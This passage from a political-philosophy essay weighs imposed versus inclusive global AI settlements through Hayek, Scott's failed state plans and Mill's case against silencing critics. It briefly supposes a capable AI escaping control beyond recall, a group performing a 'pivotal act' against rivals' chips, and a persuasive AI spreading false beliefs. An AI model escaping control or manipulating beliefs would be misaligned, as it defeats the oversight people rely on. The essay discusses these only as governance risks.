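Critics of imposition cannot simply adopt Hayek's conclusion, because he wanted people to make separate decisions and coordinate them through prices, whereas a referendum or a world assembly makes one decision for everyone. A global assembly that drew up a detailed plan for AI would be a central planner too. In *Mill, Hayek, and Liberalism*, Sunstein (2026) describes Hayek as having great faith in orders that nobody designed, but no romantic view of the people making choices within them. The claim that citizens reason well together therefore needs a different argument.

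Voting also conveys much less information than buying and selling. A voter can usually say only yes or no, once every few years, while a buyer can respond to a new price the same day. Deliberation conveys more than voting, and citizen panels can bring in people whose circumstances officials have never considered. But a panel of a hundred people would include nobody from most of the places a global settlement would affect.

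In the basic comparison, dispersed knowledge lowers both *p*, the chance that imposers choose well, and *q*, the chance that a broad procedure does. If it halves both, from 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.35 and 0.4, the ratio *p*/*q* is unchanged, and the broad procedure can still tolerate only a 0.125 risk of catastrophe while it deliberates. If the broad procedure draws on more local knowledge and *q* falls only to 0.5, the tolerable risk rises to 0.3. So Hayek's argument favours inclusion to the extent that representatives know things the imposers' advisers do not.

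Leibo and colleagues suggest an arrangement closer to what Hayek wanted, although they start from lasting disagreement about values rather than the efficient use of resources. They compare society to a patchwork quilt of communities with different norms, which live together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. Each community would shape the behaviour of the AI systems it uses, within limits the wider society sets. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would each hold some of the authority.

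A single government might force the world to accept a few limits and leave everything else to local choice, while an inclusive assembly might regulate every detail. Hayek's argument about local knowledge would then favour the imposed settlement.

### Risks that prices leave out

The tin market works because whoever uses tin has to pay for it, but a developer who trains a dangerous model does not pay for the risk to everyone else. Suppose a training run would earn its developer $10 billion but has a one in a thousand chance of killing a billion people. If each life is worth even $1 million, the expected harm is $1 trillion, a hundred times the profit. The developer's accounts omit this cost, and no court could recover the damages afterwards.

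Krier, a market enthusiast who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, accepts this limit. He thinks AI could help people bargain over harms such as noise and diesel fumes, but that nobody can put a price on a discovery that would let one person threaten civilisation. Someone who intends to release a deadly pathogen will not accept payment to stop. Krier therefore wants the state to prohibit such actions outright.

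Knowledge about this kind of danger is also mostly scientific. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends much more on biology and computing than on circumstances in a particular town. Hayek thought suitable experts might have this kind of knowledge, so his argument gives little reason to think that a broad public would judge the danger better.

### A cap on training and a plan for sharing benefits

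A defender of imposed settlements can reply that a settlement could consist of a few prohibitions, which need far less local knowledge than a full design.

To cap the computing power used to train one model, for example, a government needs to know roughly how much computing power makes a model dangerous, who has enough chips to exceed the cap, and whether a developer could hide a training run. These facts are hard to get right, but a fairly small number of engineers, chip makers and inspectors have most of them. The government does not need to know how a farmer in Kenya or a nurse in Peru uses AI.

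Suppose the same government wants to distribute the benefits of AI through retraining, medical services and support for declining towns. It would have to know which jobs will disappear in each place, what other work the people who held them could do, and whether the local clinic has a reliable internet connection. It would also have to decide what is fair. Leibo and colleagues note that some people think fairness means equal shares, while others would distribute according to need, effort or social rank. The answers would keep changing as AI improved.

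But a plan for sharing benefits can be much simpler. The government could give everyone the same amount of money and let them decide how to spend it. Krier makes a similar suggestion about access to AI. He considers vouchers for essential services, but worries that a central authority would have to define what is essential, which would bring back the planner's problem. An allowance of computing power that people could use as they liked would avoid this. The amount of local knowledge a settlement requires therefore depends mainly on how many decisions its designers make for people.

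Operating a cap requires little local knowledge, but deciding whether one is worthwhile may require a great deal, because a cap would prevent some medicines, businesses and public services from existing. A rough estimate of these losses will do if the danger is great enough, but if the danger is moderate, the government needs to know what people in different places would lose.

Leibo and colleagues argue that even a goal like preventing human extinction involves disputed values once it becomes a specific policy. People have to decide which short-term costs are acceptable and which parts of human life they most want to preserve, and many cultures place sacred values above survival. Two governments that both want to prevent extinction could reasonably set different limits on AI.

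Prohibitions also tend to grow, as governments add rules to close loopholes and exemptions to protect harmless research. Each addition requires governments to know more about particular companies and users. The two policies differ, too, in the consequences of error. A benefits plan that fails in 100 towns may still work in 900 others, but a cap set slightly too high could fail everywhere at once.

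### Whether AI can collect local knowledge

Planners have long hoped that computers would overcome Hayek's objection to central planning. Cosmos Institute recounts that Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and that Lange later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". The authorities rejected the network as too expensive. Advanced AI has revived the idea. INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026) reports that the columnist Martin Sandbu thinks recent AI makes a socialist economy possible. Streetwise Professor replied in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* that the information a planner needs is still scattered among millions of people, who often cannot put it into words.

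Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a more careful case for centralisation, based on a model of a company with a headquarters and local managers. If only the managers can hold local knowledge, the company does better when they own the shops and equipment, because ownership gives them more reason to learn and put in effort. This agrees with Hayek. But AI can turn much of what managers know into data, using sales records, cameras and transcripts, and it lets headquarters process far more data than human staff could.

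Let *N* be the number of local units and *K* the number whose information headquarters can process. Let *λ* be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of extra effort at a unit, and *α* the fraction of that value, before multiplication, that a manager could obtain without headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that, if the units are alike and their knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is better whenever

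*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 shops and *α* = 0.2, a headquarters that can process only 10 of them needs coordination to multiply the value of effort by about 12. If AI lets it process all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

Examples from retailing show that this can happen. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie company used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. However, these companies sold familiar products and could see within days whether a decision had worked. They also bought their supplies at market prices and had competitors. The designer of a worldwide AI settlement would have none of these advantages. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on the model, Goldfarb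 is also wary of drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from companies.

Goldfarb's main objection is that headquarters has unspoken knowledge too, for instance about marketing and supply chains. If AI makes that knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner may no longer need a franchise, and decisions could move away from the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but expect the advantages of coordination to be decisive when the units depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb warns that wide access to AI would also give more people the means to carry out cyberattacks and build advanced weapons, so decentralisation could strengthen the case for a cap.

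Collecting knowledge also takes work, and some of its value is lost in the transfer. cpwalker, in *Context Engineering*, describes a young company that accepted risky contract terms for three years in order to grow. An AI that learned from all of its contracts would treat those terms as normal unless a lawyer who remembered the reason for them corrected it. In the example with 100 shops, suppose that coordination would multiply the value of effort by 1.5 if headquarters knew everything the managers know. If only 70 per cent of the value survives the transfer, the effective factor is 1.05, which is below the required 1.2. cpwalker admits that the argument would fail if experts could train models to keep up with fast-changing local judgement.

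Cosmos Institute goes further and argues that AI could never fully escape human judgement, because someone has to decide what to record. This seems too strong, since the essay concedes that driving was once a standard example of unspoken skill and that cars now drive themselves. Its point about the Walkman is harder to answer, because records can't contain the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A central AI could run many experiments of its own, but only if the settlement left room for people to do things differently in different places.

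### Leaving the knowledge where it is

AI might instead make it easier for people to use their own knowledge. Krier imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their circumstances and bargains for them. If a child on your street has asthma, your family's agent could charge diesel trucks more to drive past. A truck's agent would then pay or choose another route. The driver and the city wouldn't need to know about the asthma, just as buyers of tin don't need to know why its price has risen.

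Such bargaining could settle many disputes that now require a general rule, but people would still have to decide together who holds which rights at the start. The truck company pays only if residents have a right to clean air. If the company has a right to pollute, residents must pay it to stay away, which poor residents may be unable to afford. Krier wants democratic institutions to make these choices, with AI agents helping citizens take part.

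An imposer with access to everyone's data might design a better settlement, which would raise *p*. But AI could also help millions of people explain what they need, which would raise *q*. The imposer has the added problem that people who distrust whoever is collecting the data will try to hide things. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn, too, that concentrating economic decisions could concentrate political power.

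The supply of knowledge may also shrink. According to neosimbionte's *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, the researchers Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue that AI agents can improve today's decisions while weakening people's incentives to maintain the knowledge that everyone relies on. A clinic that always follows a central system's advice may stop noticing what is unusual about its own patients, leaving less knowledge for the system to collect.

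Hayek thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods. The arrival of advanced AI is likely to bring such a period. A lasting settlement also has to suit circumstances that do not exist yet. Even a system with access to every local fact today would have to guess what people will want from AI in 2040, after they have lived with it for years.

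## What failed state plans show about designed futures

Governments have often tried to redesign the lives of millions of people at once, and the results are some evidence of how well people choose when they impose a future on others. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that so many well-intended schemes ended in disaster because planners simplified society to manage it and left out much of what made it work.

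### Legibility and the four conditions

A state cannot tax or conscript people it cannot identify, or easily vaccinate them. Early modern governments therefore made society *legible*, meaning simple enough for officials to count and manage from the centre. They made surnames permanent, standardised weights and measures, and recorded who owned each piece of land. Scott compares the results to abridged maps that show only what interested the officials. Officials with enough power could then change society to match these simplified descriptions.

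He argues that the worst disasters need four conditions together:

- **Administrative simplification:** officials reduce people and nature to a few standard categories.
- **High modernism:** planners have excessive confidence that they can redesign society scientifically from above.
- **An authoritarian state:** the government is willing and able to force the design on people.
- **A weak civil society:** people cannot organise to resist it.

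Simplification by itself is an ordinary tool of government, and welfare programmes depend on it. Even high modernism can lead to useful reforms when planners have to negotiate with organised citizens.

Scott argues that plans fail because any working system depends on habits and improvisations that nobody has written down. Workers can almost stop a factory by following every rule exactly. He calls this practical knowledge by a Greek word, *mētis*. It resembles Hayek's dispersed knowledge. In *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, DeLong (1999) placed Scott's book at the end of the Austrian economists' long struggle against central planning. But Scott did not share Hayek's faith in markets, because he thought large companies simplify the world much as states do.

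### German forests

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony were running short of wood and wanted a steady income from their forests. To count the trees on a sample plot, assistants walked side by side and marked each tree with a nail whose colour showed its size. They used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size they had passed. Mathematicians then calculated how much timber a standard tree contained.

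Foresters then planted forests that suited these calculations. They cleared the underbrush and replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of trees of the same age, usually Norway spruce or Scotch pine. The first crop was a great success, and foresters around the world copied the method. But a crop could take eighty years to mature, and the problems became obvious only after foresters had planted the second. Over two or three generations of pure spruce, production fell by 20 to 30 per cent.

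The first crop had lived off soil the old forest had built up. When foresters cleared away dead wood and underbrush, they removed the habitat of many insects, birds and mammals that helped to renew that soil. Pests that specialise in spruce also multiplied, and a storm could flatten a whole plantation of identical trees.

Local peasants could have told the planners immediately about some of the harm, because they had used the old forest for grazing, food and medicines, none of which appeared in the state's accounts. They probably could not have predicted that the soil would be exhausted, because nobody had seen it happen and scientists still do not fully understand it. An inclusive procedure might therefore have prevented the harm to peasants without saving the forest. Keeping large areas of mixed woodland would have done more to limit the damage from soil exhaustion.

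Uniform plantations still cause problems. Organikos' *The New Forestry In Germany* (2022) quotes a report in *Science* by Gabriel Popkin about a couple who had planned to sell the spruce on a hillside in eastern Germany. The slope had been green and shady four years earlier, but now it was bare except for brambles. Climate change had triggered a huge dieback of German trees.

### Tanzanian villages

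When Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania, became independent in 1961, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Its leader, Julius Nyerere, wanted them to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and where they could farm collectively using tractors. At first he insisted that nobody should be forced to move. According to African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020), less than 5 per cent of the mainland population had volunteered by 1970. In December 1973 Nyerere made living in villages compulsory.

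Scott estimates that the government moved at least 5 million people, while Askew (2008), in *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard*, puts the number at about 10 million between 1967 and 1977. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025), in *State Building in a Diverse Society*, report that over 80 per cent of the rural population lived in planned villages within a few years. Officials burned many houses so their owners could not return. In an earlier regional campaign, planning teams had one day to plan each village, and the national campaign stretched them further.

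About 60 per cent of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming. Officials often chose sites beside main roads, which were easy to inspect but could be far from water and firewood. People who lived a long walk from their fields could not guard their crops against pests. Agricultural staff also wanted single crops in straight rows, although many farmers grew coffee with bananas and beans. Evidence was already accumulating that some such mixtures were productive.

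Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere said the money spent on these imports would have bought a cow for every family. Resettlement was one cause, but Carlitz and colleagues note that severe droughts between 1974 and 1976 also led to a major food shortage.

Unlike the German foresters, the Tanzanian planners could have learned about most of their mistakes from the people they were moving. Awaaz Magazine's *The Evolution of Rural Policies in Tanzania* describes farmers who mostly ignored government staff, whose advice was often technically unsound. Some farmers complained openly. The Ruvuma Development Association represented fifteen communal villages that young party activists had started themselves. Nyerere had praised one of these villages as a model. When officials ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the villagers protested that it was hard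 work for no profit. The ruling party banned the association in 1968 and seized its property.

Nyerere also received misleading reports. Officials competed to move the most people, and they could count a site as a village once they had left a few truckloads of angry families beside some surveyors' stakes. He proudly announced that 13,065,000 people were living in 7,684 villages, but the figures did not show whether anyone was better off.

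*Engendering Villagization* draws on interviews with women in the Lindi region who remembered benefits from the forced move. Carlitz and colleagues found that people who were of primary school age during villagization, in the districts where it went furthest, later identified more strongly with the nation, respected the state's authority more, and were less likely to demand democratic accountability. The most likely cause was political education in the village schools. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to justify an imposed settlement by people's later approval, because a settlement that influences education can help produce that approval.

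### Scott's rules for planners

Scott suggests four rules that would make large plans less dangerous:

- **Take small steps.** Assume that you cannot predict the consequences, make a small change, and observe the results before making another.
- **Favour reversibility.** Prefer changes that people can easily undo.
- **Plan on surprises.** Leave room for the unexpected, for example by preparing land so that it can grow several different crops.
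- **Plan on human inventiveness.** Assume that people who join the project later will know how to improve it.

A lasting AI settlement would break at least the first two rules if it applied everywhere at once and nobody could repeal it. A training limit that expired after two years unless governments renewed it would follow them much better. But small steps help only if small failures come before catastrophic ones, and Yudkowsky denies that they would with AI. If he is right, the rules also count against building the most capable systems, because a developer could not recall one that escaped control.

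### The four conditions applied to AI

A worldwide AI settlement would have to simplify. Inspectors cannot see how dangerous a training run will be, so governments would probably measure the computing power it uses, much as the foresters measured timber. Governments would learn little from that number about how efficient the training method is or what people will do with the model. But nearly every law simplifies in similar ways, so this condition does not distinguish a dangerous settlement from an ordinary one.

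High-modernist confidence varies more. Yudkowsky is too pessimistic about controlling AI to be a typical high modernist, and Soares wanted to leave the design of the future to a wider process. Bentham's Bulldog's plan to give AIs most of the important decisions is closer to high modernism, though it would require extensive testing first.

Critics more often accuse technology companies of high modernism. In *High Modernism made our world*, published in Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell compares the officials who planned whole cities for "abstract citizens" with Silicon Valley entrepreneurs who believed that algorithms would make the world more efficient and harmonious. His main example is Facebook's attempt to connect everyone. He is less sure about language models, which do not work by explicit rules and might capture some of the unspoken knowledge that Scott valued.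 Leibo and colleagues make a related criticism of the assumption, common in AI alignment research, that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics.

If both criticisms are fair, a safety planner who stops an overconfident developer may replace one high-modernist plan with another, unless the planner only prohibits a few dangerous projects.

Whether a state that imposes an AI settlement is authoritarian depends partly on where a person lives. If Congress passed a bad AI law, only American voters could vote its members out. A company that carried out a pivotal act would not answer to any electorate.

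Civil society is not weak now, since companies lobby against AI rules and campaigners gather tens of thousands of signatures in favour of them. But Scott observes that wars, revolutions and economic collapse weaken it and give governments a reason to take emergency powers. An AI disaster could do the same, and people would also be most likely to impose a settlement at such a time. Even a healthy civil society might be unable to resist someone whose AI was much more capable than anyone else's.

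An American law that applied only to American companies would therefore not meet two of Scott's conditions, whereas a pivotal act could meet both everywhere.

### When people cannot evade the plan

Many of the plans Scott describes did less damage than they might have because people did not fully obey them. German villagers kept grazing animals and collecting firewood in the new forests. Tanzanians fled the planned villages or traded illegally, and local leaders were reluctant to fine neighbours who neglected the communal fields. In some wealthy areas, officials just relabelled existing settlements as planned villages.

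Informal work also kept official systems running. In two East German factories that Scott describes, production depended on two roles that were not in the official plan: a mechanic who could improvise repairs, and a trader who drove around the country exchanging goods such as soap powder and champagne for spare parts.

AI could make this kind of evasion much harder. A monitoring system could watch every chip or transaction, and it would have no neighbours to protect. Suppose an order would help 700 of 1,000 villages and harm the other 300 by the same amount. If 200 of the villages it would harm and 50 of the villages it would help quietly ignore it, the order helps 650 and harms 100, a net gain of 550. With perfect enforcement, the net gain falls to 400. Planners would also lose a warning, because widespread evasion can show that a rule is not working.

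Evasion is much less welcome when a single secret training run could cause a catastrophe. An AI settlement may need strict enforcement against a few very dangerous activities, but its designers could allow more leeway everywhere else and give people a quick way to appeal.

### Plans that succeeded

We cannot estimate from Scott's cases how often large plans fail, because he chose them to explain failures. He argues that the four conditions are necessary for the worst disasters, but this does not establish how many plans meet all four and still succeed. He also accepts that central direction works well for some tasks, including controlling epidemics and pollution.

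Some readers think Scott blames the wrong condition. *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets* argues that the book should have mainly criticized authoritarianism, and compares the authoritarian state to an arsonist in a list of the causes of wildfires. This criticism fits Tanzania, where the government used force after persuasion failed. It fits the forests less well, since spruce would have exhausted the soil even if an elected government had planted it.

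The campaign against smallpox is probably the best counterexample. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, reports that 10 to 15 million people were catching the disease each year when the World Health Organization began an intensified programme in January 1967. The last natural outbreak was in October 1977. The Center for Global Development puts the cost at $23 million a year.

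The aim was narrow, and officials could measure their progress towards it. Before 1967 they had mostly counted vaccinations, and some countries reported vaccinating half their people every year while smallpox kept spreading, because the vaccine was poor and nobody supervised the work properly. Counting vaccinations was the same mistake as counting villages in Tanzania. The new programme counted cases instead. It expected staff to find 75 per cent of outbreaks within two weeks and to start containing each one within 48 hours of finding it.

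The methods also varied by place. Staff in western and central Africa found that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought, and that finding and containing outbreaks quickly was vital. Other countries then adopted this approach. In Ethiopia, which had few roads, the campaign used local volunteers and helicopters.

Smallpox was an unusually easy target, however. It had no known animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one infection gave almost lifelong immunity. An international campaign against malaria had a similarly narrow aim but failed.

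The smallpox campaign was inclusive in some ways. WHO's member states approved it unanimously in 1959, and WHO had to persuade governments to take part because it could not compel them. Staff also sought village leaders' support. But ordinary people had little influence over the goal, and Issues in Science and Technology's *A Pox on Smallpox* credits the campaign's success to a relatively small group.

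The phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer had similar advantages. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments could measure how much of each chemical their industries produced, and scientists could check the results in the atmosphere. Each government decided how to make its own cuts, and poorer countries had extra time and later received money to help them. Only about two dozen countries signed at first, but every member of the United Nations eventually joined, partly under pressure from trade restrictions on countries that stayed out. When some of the replacement chemicals proved to be a serious climate problem, governments agreed in 2016 to reduce those too.

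Both examples show that central direction can work, but governments had agreed to it each time. So the examples are weak evidence for letting one company or country impose a settlement on the rest.

The Green Revolution, which spread new crop varieties and farming methods across continents, was more of a top-down project. *james c scott seeing like a state*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, credits it with saving millions of people from starvation. One participant suggests that successful plans usually expand something that has already worked, while failed ones expand something planners only expect to work. Nobody has yet tested a worldwide AI settlement on a small scale, but governments could start by trying inspections and chip monitoring in a few countries.

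A cap on AI training would have a narrow aim, like the smallpox and ozone programmes, but its results would be much harder to measure. Inspectors could count the training runs they had stopped, as health officials once counted vaccinations, but they could not tell how many catastrophes this had prevented. A useless cap might therefore look the same as a successful one for years.

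## Mill's argument against silencing rival views

People are more likely to discover that an AI settlement is failing if its opponents can keep criticising it. John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of such criticism in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues in the second chapter that nobody should silence an opinion, however few people hold it, because people lose something by silencing it whether it is true, partly true or false.

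If a silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. Mill points out that every age has held opinions that later ages found absurd. He also denies that truth always survives persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time.

Mill thinks it is more common for an opinion to be partly true than wholly true or wholly false. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly all educated people admired it. Mill thinks the admirers were closer to the truth, but that Rousseau saw things they had missed, such as the value of a simple life.

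Even a false opinion is useful, because people who never have to defend a true one forget the reasons for it, and eventually what it means. Mill called the result a "dead dogma". Suppose a government sensibly caps the computing power used to train a single AI model, then forbids anyone to question the cap. Twenty years later, its inspectors may know the cap but not the reason for it. If a new method made small training runs dangerous, they might go on checking only the large ones.

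Mill wanted people to hear opposing arguments from those who really believe them. He recommended inventing an opponent only when no real one exists, so anyone who imposed an AI settlement and silenced their critics could not replace them by asking their own staff, or a chatbot, to argue the other side.

### What it means to assume infallibility

According to Mill, anyone who silences discussion assumes their own infallibility. He meant that they decide a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not merely that they feel certain. A researcher can therefore say they are 99 per cent sure that advanced AI will kill everyone without assuming infallibility. An official who stops people from publishing the opposite view is assuming it, even if the official has doubts.

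Mill's most striking example is Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher. Mill thought no powerful person had ever had better grounds for trusting his own judgement. Marcus believed that reverence for the gods held a troubled society together. Christians openly wanted to end that reverence, and he could not see what would replace it, so he authorised their persecution out of a sense of duty.

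Historians dispute how much of the persecution Marcus ordered himself, and we cannot infer from one example how often wise rulers make such mistakes. But someone imposing an AI settlement could easily reason as Mill's Marcus did. If the settlement seems to be the only thing keeping everyone alive, people who want to abolish it will look like a threat to everyone.

The argument applies to majorities too. Mill thought that all of humanity would have no more right to silence one person than that person would have to silence humanity. A worldwide referendum that banned criticism of an AI treaty would therefore be no more justified than a dictator's decree doing the same. Mill also thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any question that is not self-evident. His argument is a reason to let everyone criticise a settlement, which is different from giving everyone a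 vote on it.

### Acting while others object

Mill himself raises an obvious objection. Governments collect taxes and fight wars although they have often been wrong about both. If the possibility of error were a reason not to act, nobody could do anything. On this view, a government that is sure an opinion is dangerous should likewise be free to suppress it.

Mill answers that we can reasonably act on an opinion when people have had every opportunity to refute it and have failed. Someone who prevents them from trying no longer has that reason for confidence.

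For example, suppose a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its training cap is sound. If the cap has a serious flaw, free critics will expose it 80 per cent of the time. If the cap is sound, they will raise a convincing but mistaken objection 10 per cent of the time. If critics are free to speak and no convincing objection appears, the government can raise its confidence to about 91 per cent. If it has banned criticism, no objection will appear whether the cap is sound or not, so its confidence should stay at 70 per cent.

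Critics may also keep quiet without a ban. Mill thought the fear of losing one's livelihood could silence people as effectively as prison, and many of the people who understand advanced AI best work for the companies that build it. If such fears made critics speak up a quarter as often, hearing no convincing objection would raise the government's confidence to only about 74 per cent.

Mill's argument therefore allows very firm policies. A government could close data centres and imprison people who hide training runs, as long as others could still examine the evidence, argue that the policy was wrong and get it changed if they won the argument. The ability to change the policy matters because Mill says we can rely on human judgement only while "the means of setting it right are kept constantly at hand". Karl Popper later applied a similar idea to political institutions.

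The argument counts much more heavily against a settlement that disables opposition. Its rulers might use AI to remove criticism from the internet, or keep all safety tests secret. They might let people complain freely but have so much power that complaints could never change anything. A pivotal act does not have to lead to any of this. If a group disabled its rivals' chips, published its reasons and then gave up control, as Soares hoped, Mill's second chapter would give little reason to object. The risk of starting a war would still be a strong reason to object.

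### Stephen's reply

In *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer and later a judge, argued against Mill that people can suppress an opinion without claiming to be infallible. We can be rationally sure that London Bridge exists, for instance, even if the law forbids anyone to deny it. A government may also suppress an opinion because it thinks that discussing the subject in public would do harm, without calling the opinion false.

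The example of London Bridge shows that Mill overstated his case, since free debate is not the only source of rational confidence: people can also go and look at the bridge. But nobody can observe the effects of a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so confidence about them depends much more on how well the arguments stand up to criticism.

Mill anticipated the point about harm. He replied that whether an opinion is harmful is itself a matter of opinion, and needs as much discussion as the opinion itself. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in a chapter reproduced on the Victorian Web, finds this answer incomplete. Suppose a government bans claims that members of some race are stupid, because at a tense time such claims would cause riots. It could still let people challenge this reason for the ban. Mill also held that we cannot judge an opinion's usefulness without knowing whether it is true.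 Ten thinks this goes too far, because the claims could cause riots whether or not they were true.

Stephen was right that a censor need not assume infallibility, because a censor can judge that an opinion is probably harmful and that banning it is worth the risk of being wrong. *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty*, the foreword to a 1993 edition of Stephen's *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, explains that he valued liberty for its contribution to society's well-being and wanted to weigh its advantages and disadvantages in each case. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick was mostly critical of the book in *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), but agreed that Stephen had found the right arguments against Mill, who wanted absolute rules that utilitarianism could not support.

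Judging each case separately works only if the judge is fairly reliable. As Ten points out, new and unpopular ideas look dangerous to most people, so a state can easily make a reasonable case for suppressing them. Someone imposing an AI settlement would be an especially poor judge if their own power were at stake.

Stephen also thought it would be a great blessing if everyone could be brought to hold true opinions without great sacrifice. A very persuasive AI might do that. Mill would have objected that people should understand the reasons for their beliefs, partly because he thought this gave them dignity. That objection goes beyond results, but there is also a practical one. If the AI convinced everyone of something false, nobody would be looking for the mistake.

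### Technical information that is itself dangerous

Mill's argument is weakest for information that would help people do great harm, such as instructions for using an AI model to design a deadly pathogen. Ten quotes a similar challenge from a critic named Watkins, who asked whether Mill's principles would have justified suppressing the scientific papers that made the atomic bomb possible.

Mill allowed some limits on speech. He thought newspapers should be free to say that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the authorities could stop someone from saying it to an angry crowd outside a corn dealer's house. Ten suggests that Mill could limit such exceptions to immediate harm. One reason is that when the harm is further off, people have time to answer a dangerous opinion with better arguments.

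This reason does not apply to a recipe for a pathogen, because nobody can argue against instructions that work. Ten also notes that some of what we now count as harm depends on laws and values that may change, but he accepts that physical injury would be harmful in any society. A ban on publishing such instructions therefore seems compatible with most of what Mill wanted to protect. People could still argue about how dangerous AI is, whether the ban is necessary and who should enforce it.

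However, the secret material may be the main evidence that a model is dangerous. If a government says a model can design pathogens but refuses to show how it knows, critics cannot check the claim. Mill describes how the Catholic Church dealt with a similar problem by letting trusted clergy read heretical books in order to answer them, while other people needed special permission. He disliked this because it gave the clergy an education that it denied to everyone else.

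For pathogen instructions, though, something like it may be the best option. Independent specialists, including some who doubt the danger, could examine the material and publish their conclusions without the details. Governments would also need a narrow definition of what they may keep secret, since officials could otherwise use the same rule to hide embarrassing test results.

### Rival visions of AI's future

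Many disputes about AI's future probably resemble the case Mill thought most common, in which each side has part of the truth. Supporters of rapid acceleration emphasise the people who will die of diseases that better AI might have cured. Supporters of open release want developers to publish model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and change it. They may be right that it is dangerous for a few companies to control the best models. Advocates of a long pause may be right that nobody knows how to control much more capable systems. Some people refuse AI on religious or cultural grounds. Their point is that even a perfectly safe AI might take over teaching, care or worship that people ought to do themselves, and the other groups can easily miss it.

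A settlement can reject any of these visions without silencing its supporters. During a long pause, people who favoured acceleration could still publish, campaign and try to win the next election. But they would lose some evidence because nobody could build the systems in dispute. Mill thought people correct their mistakes through experience as well as discussion. With open release, critics might win the argument too late, since nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have copied them. People who refuse AI could speak freely under almost any settlement, but that freedom would do them little good if every school and employer required them to use AI.

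Mill did not expect debate to convert partisans, and admitted that it often makes them more extreme. He thought it helped calmer bystanders, who in a debate over an AI settlement would include many legislators and voters.

The argument in Mill's second chapter does not support every recent complaint about exclusion. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had campaigned for an AI safety law in California, and the subpoena was for Calvin's private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees. Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidating its critics. The company replied that Encode had supported Elon Musk's lawsuit against it, and that it wanted to know who was funding the group. Whatever OpenAI intended, the risk of large legal bills may keep small organisations quiet, which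 is the kind of silence that worried Mill.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many of their own AI laws for ten years. Officials from both parties objected, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Both measures would have made it harder for state officials to try an alternative to federal policy, though they could still have criticised it.

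When David Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture in 2026, he objected that startups would lose their place in the market, not that they would be excluded from debate. Karpf's question about who should set the pace of AI is closer to Mill's concern, because if executives and officials settle a plan among themselves, other people have little chance to challenge it before it takes effect.

### Experiments in living

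In chapter 3 of *On Liberty*, Mill extends his argument from opinions to ways of life. He thought people should be free to try "experiments of living" as long as they do not injure others, because practice shows what a way of life is worth. He also thought Europe owed much of its progress to the variety of paths its people had followed. Both points are reasons to let different societies try different arrangements for AI.

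Suppose four countries of equal size are considering four rules for AI in schools. Only one rule works well, and nobody knows which. If all four countries adopt one rule chosen at random, there is a 75 per cent chance that every child gets a bad rule. If each country tries a different rule, 75 per cent of the children will get a bad one. The expected number of children with a bad rule is the same, but countries that try different rules can compare their results and copy the rule that works.

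The comparison is very different if one country's mistake can harm everyone. Suppose one of four rules for training frontier models would lead to a worldwide catastrophe. If every country adopts the same rule, chosen at random, the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent. If the countries try all four rules between them, catastrophe is certain. Mill's exception for injury to others would rule out such an experiment, so his argument supports variety in schools, hospitals and workplaces much more than in the training of very dangerous systems.

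A national experiment can also be an imposition on people inside the country. Mill was mainly defending individuals, and a government that bans or requires AI tutors overrides families who would choose otherwise. Amish communities in the United States are closer to what he had in mind. They decide locally which technologies to accept, and adults can leave, though those who do often lose close ties with their families. Countries that experiment with AI rules would similarly need to let people leave, and to let outsiders study the results so others could learn from them.

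## How often AI risk thinkers and developers have been wrong

People who write about advanced AI have made many predictions that others can now check, and AI companies have published assessments of their own systems that outsiders have reviewed. These records are evidence about *p*, the chance that imposers choose well, because anyone who imposed an AI settlement would probably come from one of these groups or rely on them.

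### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Yudkowsky's record matters especially because the case for acting alone depends heavily on his estimate of the danger. Garfinkel (2022) collected several of Yudkowsky's mistakes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected powerful nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

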